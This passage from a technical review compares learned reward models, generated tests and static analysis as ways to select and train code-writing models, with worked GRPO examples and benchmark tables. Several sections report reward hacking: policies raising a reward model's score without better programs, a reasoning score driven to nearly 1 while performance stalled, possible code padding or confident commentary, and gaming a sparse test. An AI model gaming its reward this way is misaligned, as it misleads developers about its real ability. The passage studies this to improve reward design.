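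Selection by tests can fail in a similar way. Ma and colleagues found that more candidates usually improved the result but worsened it in one experiment, where Llama3-70B wrote the programs and Llama3.1-70B wrote the tests. Based on earlier work, they think this was because a large enough sample includes incorrect programs that happen to score well on the tests.

### CodeScaler against generated tests

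*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* introduced CURE, which trains one language model to write both programs and unit tests. CURE selects the candidate program that passes the most generated tests.

This can work even when many of the tests are wrong. Suppose a generated test is correct with probability p. An incorrect program passes a correct test with probability a and an incorrect test with probability b. The paper assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. The average difference between the share of tests that a correct program passes and the share that an incorrect program passes is then:

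```
μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b
```

If p is 0.5, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, a correct program passes 50% of the tests on average and an incorrect one passes 25%. As long as the correct program has the higher expected pass rate (μ > 0) and the tests are independent, adding tests brings the chance of ranking it higher towards 100%. But if p and b are both 0.2 and a is still 0.4, the correct program passes 20% on average and the incorrect one 24%, so adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely. Scoring a program repeatedly with a scalar reward model doesn't reduce errors, because the model gives the same program the same score every time.

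The gain from selection depends heavily on the quality of the tests. GPT-4o-mini solved 12.0% of a set of CodeForces problems with one attempt per problem. Using its own tests to choose from 16 programs raised this to 13.5%, while using tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE raised it to 21.2%.

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with CURE on four benchmarks and described their results as comparable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote eight programs per problem, and for CURE it also wrote eight tests. On LiveCodeBench, CURE's choices were correct 43.63% of the time, compared with 37.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2, CodeScaler's starting point.

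The table gives CodeScaler's results on all four benchmarks, probably with the same policy. The first two columns of results come from CURE's own evaluation of that policy.

| Benchmark | One attempt | CURE, best of 16 | CodeScaler, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 31.2% | 42.7% | 41.29% |
| CodeContests | 25.9% | 34.1% | 36.82% |
| MBPP | 70.2% | 84.6% | 80.09% |
| CodeForces | 8.2% | 16.1% | 13.33% |

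These columns can't show which method selects better, because CURE had twice as many candidates and the two evaluations used mostly different problems. They suggest that both methods do considerably better than a single attempt. The closest comparison is on LiveCodeBench, where CURE's 43.63% is 2.3 points above CodeScaler's 41.29%, so tests may have a small advantage that the word "comparable" obscures.

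CodeScaler's average over the four benchmarks is 42.88% in one of the paper's comparisons and 44.15% in another, so a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence that one model is better. Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 41.17% and AceCodeRM 40.48%. The smaller versions of CodeScaler, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, average 38.16% and 39.82%, below both of those models. A developer who wants a small scorer for selection would therefore lose most of the gain from code-specific training.

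Zhu and colleagues also tested selection on programs from other model families, using 239 CodeContests problems. Choosing the best of eight programs with CodeScaler raised the share of problems solved from 18.41% to 25.10% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and from 15.90% to 21.76% for Llama-3.1-8B. Selection clearly helped, but it is unclear whether CodeScaler is better than AceCodeRM, another code reward model, because it led by only three problems with DeepSeek-Coder and four with Llama.

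#### What the time saving amounts to

CodeScaler is about ten times as fast as CURE, taking 0.31 seconds per problem against 3.20, but these figures exclude the time needed to write the candidate programs, which is the same for both methods. If writing eight programs took as long as writing eight tests, about 2.1 seconds, the totals would be 2.4 and 5.3 seconds, making CodeScaler a little over twice as fast.

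The ratio also depends on the number of candidates. CURE can reuse its tests for every candidate, so only the time it spends running them grows with the number of programs, whereas all of CodeScaler's time grows. If those times grow in proportion to the number of programs, choosing from 32 would take CURE 6.5 seconds and CodeScaler 1.25 seconds, a ratio of about five. This assumes eight tests are still enough to tell 32 programs apart.

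#### A weaker scorer can make selection worse

An earlier comparison was much less favourable to reward models. Ma and colleagues selected among programs from four language models on three benchmarks, using either a reward model or tests written by their model CodeRM-8B. Selecting with the tests worked better in all 12 combinations of language model and benchmark. These are the results on MBPP Plus, a version of MBPP with additional tests.

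| Policy | No selection | Reward model | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 49.20% | 48.40% | 66.71% |
| Llama3-70B | 69.33% | 70.60% | 72.44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.53% | 66.67% | 75.96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.59% | 69.00% | 75.20% |

For three of the four policies, the reward model's choices were worse than a single attempt. The same reward model improved the results for all four on HumanEval Plus, another set of Python problems. Selection by score can therefore make results worse, so a developer should compare it with a single attempt on the tasks that matter.

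### Selecting patches for real projects

Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Three coding agents each attempted every task 32 times, and SWE-RM chose among each agent's attempts. The study compared SWE-RM with two earlier scorers and two methods that run tests. Agentless writes tests that reproduce the reported bug and ranks patches by how many they pass. DeepSWE has a similar test-based selector and a separate learned scorer.

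| Selector | Method | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | None | | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE | Tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Learned score | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Learned score | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Learned score | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM's choices solved 52 more tasks than a single attempt by Flash and 38 more than one by Max. These results measure the effect of selection on these two agents and aren't current leading scores.

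The other selectors hardly helped. For Max, three of the four did worse than a single attempt, and the fourth solved three more tasks. SWE-RM's longer context window explains part of its lead, but probably not all of it. SWE-RM with a 64k window still reached 70.6% for Max, while the DeepSWE scorer with a 76k window reached 66.2%.

A scorer's usefulness may also depend on which agent it judges. The scorer from Jain and colleagues raised their own agent's result by 8.4 points when it chose from 26 attempts. DeepSWE's scorer, an improved version of it, raised Flash's result by only 1.6 points and lowered Max's by 0.8. The agents and the number of attempts differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test a scorer on the agent it will judge.

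SWE-RM's lead over the test-based methods shows only that a well-trained scorer can outperform weak tests, not that reading a patch is more reliable than running it. The test-based methods relied on tests written by language models, while the official tests decided whether a task counted as solved. A selector that could run the official tests would, by definition, pick a correct patch whenever the candidates included one.

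### Combining a score with tests

Tests often leave the leading patches tied, and a learned score can break the tie. In R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues combined the two in four steps:

1. The learned scorer gives each patch a number from 0 to 1, and only the patches with the highest scores stay on a shortlist.
2. The project's existing tests, called *regression tests*, check whether each shortlisted patch has broken something that used to work. Only the patches with the best result remain.
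3. A second agent writes new tests for the reported bug, and each remaining patch gets one point for every test it passes.
4. The learned score is added to these points, and the patch with the highest total wins.

Since the learned score is at most 1, it mainly breaks ties and can't outweigh a difference of two tests. In this invented example, the shortlist has three places and all four patches pass the regression tests.

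| Patch | Learned score | New tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 6 | 6.95 |
| Second | 0.90 | 8 | 8.90 |
| Third | 0.70 | 8 | 8.70 |
| Fourth | 0.15 | 9 | Not on the shortlist |

Ranking by the learned score alone would select the first patch, and by the new tests alone, the fourth. Combining the two selects the second patch, which does well on both. This helps if the fourth patch passed its ninth test only because that test was wrong, but it hurts if the scorer gave a correct patch too low a score, because that patch cannot then be selected however many tests it passes.

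Jain and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing or replacing that part. All the selectors in this table chose from the same 26 attempts per task.

| Selection method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Learned score alone | 42.8% |
| Regression tests and new tests | 43.7% |
| Learned score and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Full combination, with new tests from Agentless | 48.8% |
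| Full combination, without the shortlist | 49.8% |
| Full combination | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

Adding regression tests to the learned score solved 23 more tasks, and adding the new tests solved another 18. Regression tests also take less work than new tests, because the project already has them. Using the trained testing agent's tests instead of Agentless's solved 11 more tasks. The shortlist added only six, which could be due to chance.

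The full combination closed a little over half of the 30-point gap between a single attempt and perfect selection. On 67 tasks, it chose an incorrect patch even though the agent had also produced a correct one.

Better tests may be a cheaper way to close this gap than more attempts. With 16 attempts per task, the combination solved 47.6% of tasks. Five more attempts raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3%. The difference is only four or five tasks, but Jain and colleagues note that a run of the testing agent usually costs much less than another attempt.

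## Using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n selection, every score changes the policy a little, and the updated policy generates the next batch of programs. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of program, later batches can therefore contain more of them.

### One update on four failing programs

Zhu and colleagues train their policies with GRPO, as Venkatkrishna and colleagues did with their judges. It compares each program with others for the same task by calculating an *advantage*, which is the program's reward R minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

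```
A = (R − mean) / standard deviation
```

A positive advantage makes a program more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a policy makes four attempts at the summing task, and all of them fail the test `sum_to(3) == 6`. This table compares the pass/fail reward with invented scores from a reward model.

| Body of the function | Result for n = 3 | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Learned score | Advantage |
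|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return sum(range(1, n))` | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | +1.26 |
| `return n * (n + 1)` | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +0.63 |
| `return n` | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.63 |
| `return sorted(n)` | Error | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.26 |

When every program in a group fails, or every program passes, the pass/fail rewards all equal their average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. Groups in which every program fails are common on hard tasks. If a policy solves a task 5% of the time, all eight programs in a group will fail 66% of the time.

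The update from the learned scores makes two incorrect programs more likely. This can still help, because the first program needs only a `+ 1` to be correct and the second only a division by 2. But if the scorer had ranked the four programs in reverse, the advantages would have been just as large, and the update would have moved the policy towards calling `sorted` on a number. The pass/fail reward avoids this risk because it doesn't change the policy here.

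Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. Scores of 3.02, 3.01, 2.99 and 2.98 give the same advantages as 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the scorer gives the failing programs nearly equal scores, the differences may be pure noise, but GRPO still turns them into a full-sized update.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the answer, whereas CodeRL's critic spread a test result unevenly across the tokens. GRPO also limits how much the policy gains from one update. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its previous value brings no further gain. One overrated program therefore can't do much damage, but the damage can add up if the reward model makes the same mistake over hundreds of updates.

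### How training finds the scorer's errors

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. This can happen without the policy having any knowledge of the scorer, because training reinforces any overrated program the policy happens to write. With continued training, the score can keep rising after the programs have stopped improving, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

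Developers often add a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. If training maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence, the best possible policy gives each program a probability proportional to:

```
starting probability × e^(score / β)
```

Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of incorrect program once in 10,000 attempts, and the scorer rates it 10 points above everything else. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the policy that maximizes the score minus the penalty would write that kind of program 69% of the time. Raising β to 2 reduces this to 1.5%, but a stronger penalty also limits real improvements.

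These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because GRPO rescales the scores and real training stops well short of the best possible policy. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.005 and found that the penalty helped stabilize training on learned scores. Shum and colleagues omitted the penalty when they trained a policy with SWE-RM.

One way to detect hacking is to check the same attempts by a second method. *SeekJudge* (2026) did this for agents that operate ordinary computer applications, judging each training attempt with both a reward model and a set of rules that also served as the final test. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose 25.0 points more under the reward model CUAJudge than under the rules. For the paper's own reward model, the difference was 4.2 points.

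A stricter judge had the smallest gap, 2.9 points. But its pass rate rose by only 7.9 points, so the rules confirmed less than two-thirds of the apparent progress. The gap is therefore easier to interpret as a share of the total gain. These agents don't write programs, so the figures are weak evidence about code, but developers could use the same check on any coding tasks that have sound tests.

### CodeScaler against unit tests

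Zhu and colleagues trained policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters on DeepCoder's contest problems, using either unit tests or one of three reward models to compute the reward. The table shows the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Unit tests (RLVR) | 37.01 | 39.12 |
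| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Every reward improved the policy, but only CodeScaler improved it more than test results did. When used to train the smaller policy, CodeScaler led Skywork-Reward-V2, the model it started from, by 9.2 points. Its lead was only 2 or 3 points when the two models were used to select the best of eight programs, so a reward model that is modestly better for selection can evidently be much better for training.

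The results on each benchmark show where CodeScaler gained on the tests.

| Benchmark | 8 billion, tests | 8 billion, CodeScaler | 14 billion, tests | 14 billion, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 23.60 | 24.80 | 25.94 | 27.55 |
| CodeContests | 32.00 | 33.94 | 34.30 | 39.33 |
| MBPP | 76.01 | 75.90 | 75.45 | 81.61 |
| CodeForces | 16.43 | 19.61 | 20.79 | 24.89 |

The larger policy's biggest gain is on MBPP, but its score there after training with DeepCoder's tests looks unusually low. That score is below the smaller policy's, and the same 14-billion-parameter policy reached 78.39 and 77.54 when it trained on the weaker tests of KodCode and rStarCoder. A better run with DeepCoder's tests might therefore narrow the gap, although CodeScaler still leads by 3.6 points when MBPP is excluded. CodeScaler's 1.55-point lead with the smaller policy is much less certain because the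 tables give no spread between repeated runs.

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage over the tests that supplied its labels to its finer scores, which distinguish between programs that receive the same mark from the tests. The four failing programs show how this could work. However, CodeScaler also benefited from the RLVR run that supplied its labels and from the earlier training of Skywork-Reward-V2. A fairer comparison would be with a policy trained on tests for longer, using as much extra computation as went into CodeScaler.

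CodeScaler also beat the generated tests of KodCode and rStarCoder. The smaller policy averaged 35.26 with CodeScaler against 33.54 with the tests on KodCode, and 36.07 against 35.43 on rStarCoder. The larger policy gained 1.71 points on KodCode and 2.18 on rStarCoder. CodeScaler's labels came from other problems, so these results are better evidence that a learned score can replace weak tests.

To try training without any tests, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems and combined them with DeepCoder's 24,000. The smaller policy's score rose 14.64 points over the starting model, to 39.60. Training on DeepCoder alone had raised it by 13.60 points, so the new problems added about one point.

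The other reward models worked poorly with the larger set. With Skywork-Reward-V2, training collapsed as the policy's answers grew extremely long and their scores dropped. The best version before the collapse averaged 30.98. With AceCodeRM, the policy kept getting worse, and its reported average was 32.43. The Skywork collapse suggests that a poor reward can make training unstable as well as lead to reward hacking. It doesn't look like ordinary reward hacking, because hacking raises the score.

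### What the two safeguards do

Zhu and colleagues give a reward of exactly 0 to any program that fails the syntax check described earlier, and to any answer that contains several separate code blocks. Every valid program with raw score z receives:

```
ln(1 + e^z)
```

This function is always positive, so a valid program gets a higher reward than an invalid one. Suppose a group contains three valid programs with raw scores of 4, −1 and −3, and one that doesn't parse.

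| Program | Raw reward | Advantage | Transformed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, scores 4 | 4 | +1.57 | 4.018 | +1.73 |
| Valid, scores −1 | −1 | −0.39 | 0.313 | −0.46 |
| Valid, scores −3 | −3 | −1.18 | 0.049 | −0.62 |
| Doesn't parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |

With raw rewards, the broken program scores higher than two valid ones, so training would favour broken code over weak but valid code. The transformation ranks the broken program last, but only by a small margin, because it squeezes low scores together.

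The transformation hardly changes high scores. In the black and white balls example, the incorrect program's score goes from 7.53 to 7.531 and the correct program's from 3.97 to 3.989. The transformation keeps valid programs in the same order, so it can't correct a ranking mistake.

Zhu and colleagues tested the syntax check and the transformation only together, so there are no separate figures for them. Adding both to Skywork-Reward-V2 raised the smaller policy's average from 29.33 to 32.00, and replacing Skywork-Reward-V2 with CodeScaler raised it further to 38.56. The better scorer therefore accounts for about 6.6 points of the 9.2-point gain, and the two safeguards for the other 2.7. The main comparison used Skywork-Reward-V2 without either safeguard, which makes it look weaker than it is. Even with both, the policy's average was 5 points lower than with the tests as the reward.

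Early in training, 30% to 37% of the generated programs were invalid. By step 250, this had fallen to about 7% for the smaller policy and 1.3% for the larger one.

The evidence on reward hacking is encouraging but limited. Over the first 200 steps, the smaller policy's average score rose from 1.73 to 8.82. Zhu and colleagues see no signs of hacking in this rise, but a policy that was exploiting the scorer would produce the same pattern. Their longer experiment is more informative. Over 650 steps of training, with checks every 50, both the score and the share of correct programs rose steadily.

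That rules out severe hacking in this run, but the conditions were favourable because CodeScaler had been trained on programs that the same starting policy wrote for the same problems. Even though correctness improved, some of the score increase could also have been undeserved, as happened with the computer-use agents.

A policy might exploit weaknesses in the reward model, such as a preference for long programs. Zhu and colleagues found 166 groups in which the lowest-scoring program was correct. These correct programs were half as long as incorrect ones that also scored low, and they more often divided the work among several functions, which is usually considered good style. When the top-scoring program was incorrect, it came with 38% more written reasoning than when it was correct. CodeScaler reads only the code, so that reasoning can't have raised the score directly. Comparing program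 length across training steps for the same problems would help show whether the policy had learned to pad its code.

### When a good selector makes a poor reward

Shum and colleagues also used the two scorers mentioned earlier as rewards. Their selection gains were nearly equal (4.7 and 4.5 points), but their AUCs differed by 0.095. The model improved steadily when trained with the scorer that had the higher AUC and better calibration, while training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

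Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every score. The two scorers from the earlier example with programs P to U show the difference. Both choose P, and both have an AUC of 0.889. GRPO would turn their scores into these advantages:

| Program | Tests passed | Advantage from Scorer 1 | Advantage from Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | +1.19 | +1.51 |
| Q | 10 | +0.83 | +0.76 |
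| R | 10 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| S | 8 | +0.47 | −1.51 |
| T | 4 | −0.95 | −0.76 |
| U | 0 | −1.66 | +0.38 |

Training with Scorer 2 would make the model more likely to generate U, which fails every test, and less likely to generate R, which is correct. Scorer 1's error is milder, since it mainly gives too high a score to a program that passes eight tests.

Shum and colleagues argue that both AUC and calibration matter for training. AUC matters because each incorrect attempt that scores above a correct one pushes the policy in the wrong direction. They also argue that a perfectly calibrated score produces the same average update as the true correctness labels.

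That argument doesn't hold in general. As noted earlier, a scorer can be perfectly calibrated while giving every attempt at a task the same score, which would leave GRPO nothing to learn from. Conversely, adding 0.2 to every score for a task would worsen calibration without changing any advantage, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Calibration may still be a useful warning sign, since the scorer that caused the collapse was poorly calibrated. But that scorer also had a lower AUC and less varied training data, and the experiment didn't isolate which of these differences caused the collapse. The experiment does show that selection results alone are a poor basis for choosing a reward.

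### Adding the score to the test result

For the final SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues combined the learned score s, which runs from 0 to 1, with the result of the tests:

```
reward = 1 + s       if the attempt resolved the task
         s           if it finished without resolving the task
         −0.5 + s    if it did not finish
```

A resolved attempt earns between 1 and 2, and an unresolved one earns at most 1, so a resolved attempt never earns less. The score mostly ranks attempts with the same outcome. But an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 earns 0.4, which is more than a finished but unsuccessful attempt with a score of 0.3 earns.

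Combining the score with test results can also make up for some faulty tests. Suppose the tests reject all 16 attempts at a task, but SWE-RM gives 0.9 to one that is correct. The policy would learn nothing from the tests alone, while the combined reward would be higher for the correct patch. However, an incorrect patch that passed the tests would still get a higher reward than the correct one.

Shum and colleagues trained a policy with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on tasks from real software projects. With a reward that combined test results and the learned score, the policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt per task, against 51.8% with tests alone, a difference of 15 tasks out of 500. With the learned score alone, it improved faster at first but converged at a lower level, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores.

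The ranking is similar on four other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and the last row is for a weaker reward model trained on only 5,000 attempts.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
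| Poorly calibrated scorer alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward leads on every benchmark, so its 3-point advantage on SWE-bench Verified is less likely to be due to chance. SWE-RM alone and tests alone are nearly tied. The weaker scorer did much worse, but poor calibration may be only part of the reason, because SWE-RM was trained on about 20 times as much data.

### Why the two studies disagree about replacing tests

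Zhu and colleagues conclude that a learned score can replace tests, while Shum and colleagues recommend using both. Based on the quality of the tests, one would expect the opposite, since DeepCoder's tests are more reliable than those from real projects and should be harder for a learned score to beat.

The difference between the scorers' tasks is a more likely explanation. CodeScaler scores short contest programs, and it learned from a policy much like the one it later trained. SWE-RM scores long trajectories on real projects, where success may depend on files that are not in its input.

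SWE-RM's input also includes the agent's commentary, so a policy could raise its score by describing its work more confidently, without changing the patch. This can't work on CodeScaler, which takes only the code as input.

The choice of problems in the second study may have favored the tests. Shum and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too difficult, which leaves fewer groups in which every attempt gets the same test result. A learned score has less to add when the tests already distinguish between attempts.

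The disagreement is also smaller than the conclusions suggest. SWE-RM alone matched the tests on four benchmarks, and CodeScaler's lead was small for one of the two policies. Both scorers depended on tests for their labels, so the studies show only that tests on some problems can support training on others, not that developers can do without tests altogether. Adding CodeScaler's score to DeepCoder's test results would show whether the tests provide information that the score misses.

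### Scoring the reasoning

A reward model can also judge the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) had a language model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved versions and deliberately damaged ones, which might contain a factual error or skip a logical step. It then trained a reward model on pairs of these versions with the Bradley–Terry loss.

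The policy's reward has up to three parts. An answer earns 1 for the right format and 1 for passing every test. It also earns its reasoning score, which runs from 0 to 1, but only if it passes every test. A correctly formatted answer with a reasoning score of 0.2 therefore earns 2.2 if it passes, while one with a reasoning score of 0.9 earns 1 if it fails.

Under this condition, the scorer adds nothing to a group in which every program fails, so it can't solve the problem of the four failing programs. Its mistakes also can't reward a failing program. When several programs pass, the scorer helps because it can favour the ones with better reasoning.

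Fan and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter policy that averaged 50.4% across several benchmarks. Training it with rewards for tests and format raised the average to 54.9%, and adding the reasoning score raised it to 58.5%. On LiveCodeBench, adding the reasoning score improved results from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones. The policy solved 9.7% of hard problems with or without the reasoning score, possibly because it rarely solved hard problems during training, so the score rarely applied to them.

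The improvement is notable because the scorer gave the better reasoning a higher score in only 62.6% of 219 pairs that people had checked. The scorer may still be useful because it is applied only to correct programs.

When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score to every answer, the score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the policy's performance stalled. The policy had learned to write reasoning that scored well without writing better programs. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as requiring the program to pass every test.

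The version that failed has almost the same structure as SWE-RM's combined reward. In both, every attempt receives a learned score between 0 and 1, and a failing attempt can't receive a higher reward than a successful one with the same format or completion status. That limit evidently doesn't prevent reward hacking. When every attempt fails, training still encourages the ones with higher learned scores. SWE-RM was trained to predict whether an attempt is correct, so its ranking of failures may be useful, but a score for well-written reasoning is much less closely related to whether the program works.

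### Rewards without tests or a learned scorer

Some rewards need neither tests nor a reward model. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on diffusion code models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. One reward came from Pylint, a static analyzer for Python that looks for problems such as undefined names and unused variables. Others checked only whether software could extract the code from the answer, whether the code parsed, or whether it resembled a reference solution.

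The table shows the results for a model called DiffuCoder. A task counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass the tests.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Extractable code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Static analysis | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Similarity to a reference | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |

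Static analysis worked better than tests as a reward on all three benchmarks and took about a tenth less time per attempt. But Pylint's score doesn't depend on the task, so `return n` could score highly as a solution to the summing problem. Rewarding any extractable code, regardless of quality, also produced most of the gain on HumanEval. Static analysis probably did better because the tests were a poor reward here. The training problems were hard, and nearly every program failed.

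A second model, Dream-Coder, scored only 4.0 on LiveCodeBench when trained with static analysis as the reward, close to the 3.6 it scored with tests. It scored 8.1 when rewarded for producing extractable code. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of static analysis as substantial but not universal.

These results matter for learned rewards because they show that a reward can outperform tests without measuring correctness. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, also describes work in which random and incorrect rewards were as effective as correct ones for some language models, including Qwen2.5-Math. CodeScaler's policies come from the related Qwen3 family, so training them with random scores would be a useful control. The large differences between CodeScaler, AceCodeRM and Skywork-Reward-V2 suggest, though, that the quality of the score mattered in the CodeScaler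 study.

### What developers say about learned rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has given reasons both for and against learned rewards. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) acknowledges that running code already gives a pass/fail result, but says some problems have too few tests to cover every case. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model on the test results. On its internal sets of LeetCode problems, training with this model's scores worked clearly better than training with the raw test results, and DeepSeek used the reward model in later experiments.

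Six months later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) said that DeepSeek had switched to scoring LeetCode solutions with test cases. It used fixed rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and kept a reward model for answers that rules couldn't check, such as creative writing. The preference data for that model included the reasoning behind each reward, to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

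*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) again used unit tests to reward code when training a reasoning model. It also describes reward hacking of a reward model for helpfulness. The policy learned to write answers that scored well but didn't match what people preferred, and its performance on complex reasoning could suffer.

These reasons are compatible, since one concerns gaps in the tests and the other errors that a policy can exploit. Their relative importance may depend on how long training lasts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, while Zhu and colleagues used eight GPUs for their experiments. A much longer run gives the policy more opportunities to find a scorer's mistakes, so CodeScaler's stability over 650 steps doesn't show whether it would be safe at that scale.

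A policy can also exploit tests, especially when they cover little of the task. For example, if `sum_to(0) == 0` is the only test, a policy can earn full marks by writing a function that always returns 0.

In December 2025, Shum and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that developers of coding agents had widely adopted execution feedback, and named Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as examples. They wanted to add a learned score because tests can be wrong and can't distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail. They described their study as the first to use such a score in reinforcement learning for software agents, which suggests that earlier published training methods for these agents relied on tests.

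## Scores on unfamiliar or altered code

Developers often use a reward model on code unlike its training data. The policy that generates the code may have improved, it may write in another programming language, or its programs may contain unusual names and comments. A reliable reward model should still score correct programs above incorrect ones.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues built four test sets to measure some of these changes separately. They had trained their judges on 50,000 lists of contest programs written by four small language models, and every wrong program in those lists passed at most half of its tests. The first test set contains the same kind of lists for new problems, and each of the others changes one condition. The last three columns show how often judges of three sizes, trained with the full recipe, picked the one correct program. Random guessing would be right 32.1% of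 the time.

| Test set | Lists | Problems | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 3,000 | 456 | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Programs by stronger models | 3,000 | 151 | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of tests | 3,000 | 137 | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Altered versions of the first set | 18,000 | 456 | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |

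The altered programs come from the first set, so those two rows are directly comparable. The other two sets use different problems, which may be easier or harder. They also contain 20 or more lists per problem, so the paper's margins of error for these results, all below one point, are probably too small.

### A stronger policy

A stronger policy tends to write tidier code even when the code is wrong, so tidiness becomes a worse guide to correctness. For the second test set, Venkatkrishna and colleagues replaced each small model with a larger one from the same family, for example, Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-70B. The wrong programs still fail at least half of their tests, so their mistakes aren't necessarily subtler.

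The judges in the table lost between 3 and 8 points, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues describe them as robust to this change. That description fits the full recipe best, since 14-billion-parameter judges trained with cheaper recipes lost 7 to 10 points. Even with the full recipe, a 7-billion-parameter judge built on Olmo3 lost 12. Some of the loss may come from harder problems, because a problem on which a 70-billion-parameter model fails half the tests is probably hard.

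The change is also small by current standards. The "stronger" models all date from 2023 or 2024, so these results don't show whether a 14-billion-parameter judge could score the output of a much more capable policy.

The same judge came close to the best possible result on code from a familiar policy. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the four small models used to produce the training data, wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The judge's choices solved 24.8% of the problems. Random choices would have solved 15.6% and perfect choices 26.2%, so the judge achieved 87% of the possible gain over random choice.

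### Wrong programs that are nearly right

A reliable scorer should rank a program that passes nine out of ten tests at least slightly below a correct one. Judges of every size had more trouble with these nearly correct programs than with any other change tested. Accuracy fell by more than 21 points for each of the two larger judges, and the smallest judge was only 9 points more accurate than guessing.

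The programs in these lists resemble each other more closely than those in the other sets, and their errors affect fewer inputs. A judge may have to follow a program through one unusual case to find the mistake. Long reasoning helped, since the 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote only a short analysis scored 44.2%. On-policy training didn't help, since the judge trained without it scored 67.6%, slightly more than the judge trained with the full recipe.

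Faulty tests may explain some of the apparent mistakes. Each problem has about 25 tests, so a correct program that fails three faulty ones would count as a wrong program that passes 88%. At 14 billion parameters, Kendall's tau, which measures the ranking of whole lists, fell from 0.60 on the first set to 0.31 on this one. But with so few tests, two wrong programs may differ by only one, in which case their order means little.

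Scalar models have trouble with nearly correct programs too. CodeScaler performed at chance level on Themis's nearly correct pairs. This weakness probably matters more as a policy improves, because more of its wrong programs will be nearly correct. None of the four test sets combines stronger models with nearly correct programs, although a developer would often face both.

### Another programming language

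A scorer has to judge each program by the rules of its language. Suppose a Java version of candidate A keeps its total in a 32-bit `int`. The total overflows once n reaches 65,536, and the program returns a wrong answer. Python's integers have no such limit, so the same method can be correct in Python but wrong in Java.

Zhu and colleagues tested CodeScaler on HumanEval-X, a set of 164 elementary problems, each available in five programming languages. Qwen3-8B wrote eight programs for each problem, and the reward model chose one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

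| Language | One attempt | Skywork-Reward-V2's choice | CodeScaler's choice | CodeScaler's gain over one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 4.1 |
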